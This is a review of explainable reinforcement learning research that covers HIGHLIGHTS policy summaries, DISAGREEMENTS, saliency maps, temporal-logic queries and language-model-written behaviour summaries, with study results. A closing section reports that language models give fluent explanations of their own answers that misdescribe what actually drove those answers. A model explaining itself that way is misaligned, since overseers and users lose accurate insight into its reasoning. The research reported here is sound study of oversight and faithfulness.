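Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. He credits Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne with the framework for policy summaries and uses HIGHLIGHTS as the main example of summaries made from sequences of behavior. He counts 29 works on policy summaries, 13 of them based on sequences, compared with 88 that express the policy itself in a readable form, such as a decision tree. Ofra Amir co-wrote at least six of the 13, and she was also the journal's associate editor for the survey.

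Amir and Amir tested their method on people, which was uncommon. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly in the field, only 55 included a user study.

Other groups have changed how a program finds the situations to show. Sequeira and Gervasio, for example, use information such as how often a situation occurs and how confident the agent is. HIGHLIGHTS can show only situations that the agent reaches in its simulations, so a viewer may learn nothing about how the agent copes with unfamiliar ones. Frost and colleagues address this by using a separate policy to reach states that the agent did not see in training, and then showing what the agent does from there. *Know your Trajectory* (2025), which cites HIGHLIGHTS, still uses importance scores to analyze trajectories, or sequences of states and actions.

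Boggess, Kraus and Feng extended policy summaries to teams in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). They point out that HIGHLIGHTS and other earlier methods assume a single policy. In a team of rescue robots, each robot may have its own policy and see only its immediate surroundings, so the operator also needs to know which robots will work together and in what order they will do things.

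Their method combines the robots' records of completed tasks into a Hasse diagram, which shows which tasks must come before others. Each task has a node labeled with the robots that carried it out, and arrows link each robot's task to its next one. The program then removes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant. Suppose one robot clears rubble, another puts out a fire, and the two then rescue a victim together. The diagram has arrows from the rubble and the fire to the victim, but none between the rubble and the fire, because the robots' separate records do not show which came first.

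In a study with 20 participants, people correctly answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions with summaries based on these diagrams, and 3.1 with a separate graph for each robot. Of seven ratings of the summaries' quality, only completeness differed significantly. The study did not include video clips, so it doesn't show how the diagrams compare with HIGHLIGHTS.

The diagrams are also much smaller than the graphs. In the largest search-and-rescue test, with nine robots and seven tasks, a diagram had 8 nodes, compared with 534 for the graphs. But each diagram covers one run, while the graphs covered 100 runs, each of which produced a different diagram. In the user study, Boggess and colleagues showed people the three most frequent plans, a choice that could hide a rare but dangerous one.

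## What the Technion lab's later studies found

Amir's CONVEY project runs from 2023 to 2027 on a €1,470,250 Starting Grant from the European Research Council. The project's CORDIS description, *Helping humans understand AI agent behaviour*, lists three gaps in explainable AI. Most methods explain single decisions, which is not enough for agents that act over long periods. Most ignore who the user is and what they need to know. Most also don't let the user ask questions. Amir and her co-authors had worked on the first two gaps in three studies published before the grant began.

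### How people fill in what a summary leaves out

A summary shows what an agent does in a few situations, and the viewer has to guess what it would do in others. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues tested whether people guess by imitation, based on what the agent did in similar situations, or by first inferring its goals, as in inverse reinforcement learning (*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, 2019).

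Lage and colleagues used one program to choose examples for imitation and another to choose them for goal inference. The first repeatedly adds the example that most reduces wrong predictions about the remaining states. The second chooses short sequences that rule out as many wrong explanations of the agent's rewards as possible. In simulations, a computer that used one method to make predictions usually did much worse with examples chosen for the other.

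The human study had 147 participants and two tasks. In one, an agent treated simulated HIV patients, using six blood measurements to decide whether to give each of two drugs. The researchers disguised the drugs' names. In the other, an agent moved around a grid of colored tiles, with a hidden reward for each color. Participants studied a summary and then predicted the agent's action in nine new states.

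| Correct predictions | HIV treatment | Colored grid |
|---|---|---|
| People with a summary chosen for imitation | 45% | 38% |
| People with a summary chosen for goal inference | 33% | 37% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 20% |
| Computer with the matching summary | 67–78% | 78–100% |

In the HIV task, 78 percent of participants described comparing patients with similar ones in the summary, and only one participant described inferring a goal. Predictions were significantly more accurate with the imitation summary. In the grid task, 27 percent described inferring goals and 15 percent described imitating, while the other answers were too vague to classify. The kind of summary made no significant difference to accuracy in this task. People who described inferring goals predicted 66 percent of the actions correctly, compared with 27 percent for those who described imitating, but these figures come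 from only 31 people.

The study used one summary of each kind per task, so the HIV result may partly reflect the examples in those summaries. The summaries also differed in layout, with the imitation summary showing separate states and the other showing sequences. Even the better group in the HIV task predicted fewer than half of the agent's decisions, which would be a poor basis for relying on a real treatment agent.

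### Adding saliency maps to the clips

A clip shows what an agent does but not what information it uses. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could reveal that information.

Huber and colleagues' agents used deep neural networks to play the Atari version of Pac-Man, which has nine possible actions instead of four. Some of these actions overlap, so the agents had rarely used a few of them, and the Q-values for those few were unreliable. The original HIGHLIGHTS score depends on the worst action's Q-value, so it no longer worked well. They instead used the gap between the Q-values of the best two actions.

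They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the Q-value of an action and works backward through the network. At each layer, it divides the value among the neurons according to how much each contributed, until every pixel has a share. The video then shows the most relevant pixels in green.

The 133 participants saw clips chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version that avoids similar clips, or at random from the agent's play. Half of each group also saw saliency maps. One agent learned from the normal game score, another got rewards only for eating power pellets, and a third lost extra points when a ghost caught it. Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose the better player from each pair of agents.

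| Clips shown | Correct choices between agents | Score for picking the important objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 1.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 2.50 |
| Random, with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Without maps, people did significantly better on both measures with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. With maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had a significant advantage only for picking objects. Adding maps produced no significant improvement, though it came close for the choice between agents with random clips (p = 0.062) and for the written descriptions of strategy with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = 0.088). With random clips, the score for picking objects was half as high with maps as without. The reported test apparently checked only for improvement, so it doesn't establish whether the maps did harm.

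Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. In the groups that had them, fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers about strategy mentioned the green marks. Others may have misread the maps. In pilot studies, some people admired an agent whose attention was spread across the screen because they thought it was considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. Participants with training in AI did better with maps when choosing between agents, but only 17 of them did that task. Huber and colleagues also found that the maps did not always change with the action they were supposed to explain, so they may do little to explain why the agent chose one action over another.

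The result also matters for research on local explanations. Anyone who tests them has to choose which decisions to explain, and this choice may affect people's understanding more than the explanations do.

### Showing where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes one agent at a time. Two good agents may consider the same moments important and act alike in them, so their summaries look similar even if the agents differ elsewhere. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, proposed a method called DISAGREEMENTS that looks for the differences directly:

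1. One agent, the Leader, acts in a simulator. In each state, the program checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take.
2. If the actions differ, the Disagreer goes its own way for a few steps while the program records what happens.
3. The program then returns the Disagreer to the point where they split, and it follows the Leader until the next disagreement.
4. After ten simulations, the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.

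This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the program has to rank them. Two agents may each be sure that the other is wrong and still end up in the same place, for example after passing a car on different sides. The program therefore compares where they end up. It first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, since different agents may use different scales. An agent's rating of a state is its highest rescaled Q-value there, and V is the sum of both agents' ratings. If the Leader's path ends in state x and the Disagreer's in state y, the importance of the disagreement is:

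Importance = |V(x) − V(y)|

Three invented disagreements on a highway show how the score works. Each sum gives the Leader's rating first and then the Disagreer's.

| Leader's choice / Disagreer's choice | Leader's end state | Disagreer's end state | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake a truck / stay behind it | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Pass on the left / pass on the right | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 0.1 |
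| Drive fast / keep a long distance | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0 |

The summary would show the truck first. In the last row, the agents have opposite priorities, so their ratings cancel out and their disagreement gets no importance. This is a weakness because a buyer choosing between a cautious car and a fast one, an example Amitai and Amir use themselves, would want to see this kind of difference.

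In the first experiment, 74 participants compared three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The agents averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. For all three pairs, people chose the better agent significantly more often with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS. With HIGHLIGHTS, many rejected the best agent because it seemed indecisive, an impression that probably came from a single clip in which the frog jumped back and forth between logs.

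Part of the advantage may come from seeing more footage of each agent. Both groups watched two videos of five clips each, but each DISAGREEMENTS video showed both agents, so the DISAGREEMENTS group saw each agent in ten clips instead of five.

The second experiment had a weaker result. In it, 45 participants watched driving agents and judged which had more of a certain trait, such as keeping its distance from other cars. DISAGREEMENTS was significantly better for one of the two pairs of agents, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Most participants found the two methods equally helpful. The choice of method made no significant difference to people's confidence or satisfaction in either experiment.

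### Letting the user ask

In *ASQ-IT* (2024), Amitai, Amir and Avni let users describe a behavior and then watch clips of the agent doing it, whereas in the other three studies a program decided what people saw. They cite social science research that treats a good explanation as a dialogue.

The user builds a query in an interface, and the system translates it into a form of linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. Suppose a user wants to see how a car overtakes. A simple query, invented here, would ask for clips in which the car starts in the right lane and has a vehicle ahead of it until it reaches the left lane. In symbols:

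right ∧ (ahead U left)

The sign ∧ means "and", and U means "until". Suppose the record of the car's driving contains these steps:

| Step | Car's lane | Vehicle ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | No |
| 2 | Right | Yes |
| 3 | Middle | Yes |
| 4 | Left | No |

To search the record, a program can turn the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads one step at a time and tracks which conditions the car has met. A clip can't start at step 1, because there is no vehicle ahead and the car is not yet in the left lane. A vehicle is ahead at steps 2 and 3, and the car reaches the left lane at step 4, so the user sees steps 2 to 4. If the road had been clear at step 3, the automaton would have rejected this clip too.

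In user studies, people without special training could understand and write queries, and the system helped them identify faulty behavior. But users still need some idea of what to look for, a problem that summaries were meant to solve. Users could combine the two approaches by looking for suspicious behavior in a summary and then checking it with queries. Huber and colleagues had planned a similar system that starts with a summary and adds saliency maps only on request.

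CORDIS's *Conveying Agent Behavior to People* lists one other publication from the project, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2024). In it, Amitai, Septon and Amir showed people what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Participants did significantly better when they also saw a breakdown of the agent's expected rewards for each action.

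### Summaries written by a language model

People who watch clips have to find the patterns themselves. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, gave this job to a large language model. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, extended the method to longer games. It works as follows:

1. A program called a captioner turns each observation and action into words. It might record that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left, and then that it moves forward.
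2. The language model receives the captions and rewards from many episodes, along with a description of the task, and writes a short account of how the agent behaves.
3. If the record is too long, the model summarizes parts of it and then summarizes the summaries.
4. The model writes several versions. A second model converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program calculates the average. It then ranks the versions by their distance from the average and picks the one in the middle. Versions near the average tend to be too general, while distant ones contain more specific detail.

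Most of the tests used MiniGrid, a set of small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid. One agent could see only the squares close to it. According to its summary, it followed the right-hand wall until something blocked its way and reacted only to nearby objects.

To check the model's summaries, graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two minutes of each agent's play and wrote their own. Recall is the share of the students' points that also appeared in the model's summary. Precision is the share of the model's points that the students accepted. Partial matches counted as half. In the 2025 version, mean recall was 0.814 and mean precision was 0.819 across six agents. In the 2026 version, they were 0.840 and 0.839 across eight. The scores for the original six did not change, so the increase comes entirely from the two new agents, which play Crafter, a game similar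 to Minecraft.

Mean recall for each agent ranged from 0.687 to 0.931, so some summaries missed nearly a third of what the experts noticed. The precision scores may be too high, because when a summary included a point that an expert had not made, the expert only had to say whether they agreed, and it is easy to agree with a plausible sentence. Experts did reject some claims, though. For example, all three who assessed one agent rejected the statement that it frequently checked for walls.

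The user study compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Its 192 participants watched two minutes of an agent's play and then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on all eight measures, including clarity and usefulness, and 75.5 percent preferred it overall. They then used one kind of summary to identify the matching agent from three short videos. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the text and the clips for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39), but participants who used the text were significantly more confident when identifying the short-sighted agent.

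Some participants liked the text because they thought it explained why the agent acted as it did. One wrote that the agent seemed to turn at random in the video and that "the summary explains why." But the language model received only captions and rewards and had no access to the agent's neural network, so any reason in its summaries was a guess based on behavior. A reader could easily mistake such a guess for knowledge of how the agent works.

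Both versions used GPT-4 Turbo. A newer model could read longer records and might make fewer mistakes, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what the method can do. A better language model would still need captions. In these games, the researchers could write rules to produce them, but a robot would probably need a vision model to describe what its camera sees, and errors in those descriptions would carry over into the summary.

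### Faithful explanations, updates and takeovers

Language models can also give fluent but wrong explanations of their own answers. A June 2025 paper by Admoni, Amir, Assaf Hallak and Yftah Ziser presents a method for checking these explanations. It estimates how much each part of a question influenced the model's answer and how much each part influenced its explanation. Suppose a model recommends a scan for a patient. If changing the patient's age would change the recommendation, but the explanation is mainly about a cough, the explanation doesn't match what influenced the recommendation.

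The team applied the method to several datasets and model families. How well a model's explanations matched its answers had little to do with its accuracy, so an accurate model may still give misleading reasons. Comparing the order of the most influential parts was more reliable than comparing the size of their influence. Training models to prefer better-matched explanations improved the match without making their answers worse. Admoni acknowledges earlier research suggesting that such measures capture whether a model is self-consistent. A consistent explanation could still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

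She also plans to study this kind of preference training more generally, since small changes in the training data can cause large changes in a model's behavior. She wants to limit how far training can move a model from its starting point.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied agents that developers update using human feedback. An update can leave the policy unchanged or make it worse, for example when there is too little feedback or people's preferences conflict, so users have to judge whether the new version is better. This resembles the problem that DISAGREEMENTS addresses, with the old and new versions as the two agents. In the experiment, participants gave an agent feedback themselves.

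Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *Trust Me on This*, considered a person who can temporarily take over from an agent, as a driver can in a partly automated car. The agent may do something dangerous if nobody can take over, but it is of little use if the person takes over too often. A good explanation would prevent only unnecessary takeovers. An explanation that only made people more confident, as the text summaries did for the short-sighted agent, could also prevent necessary ones.
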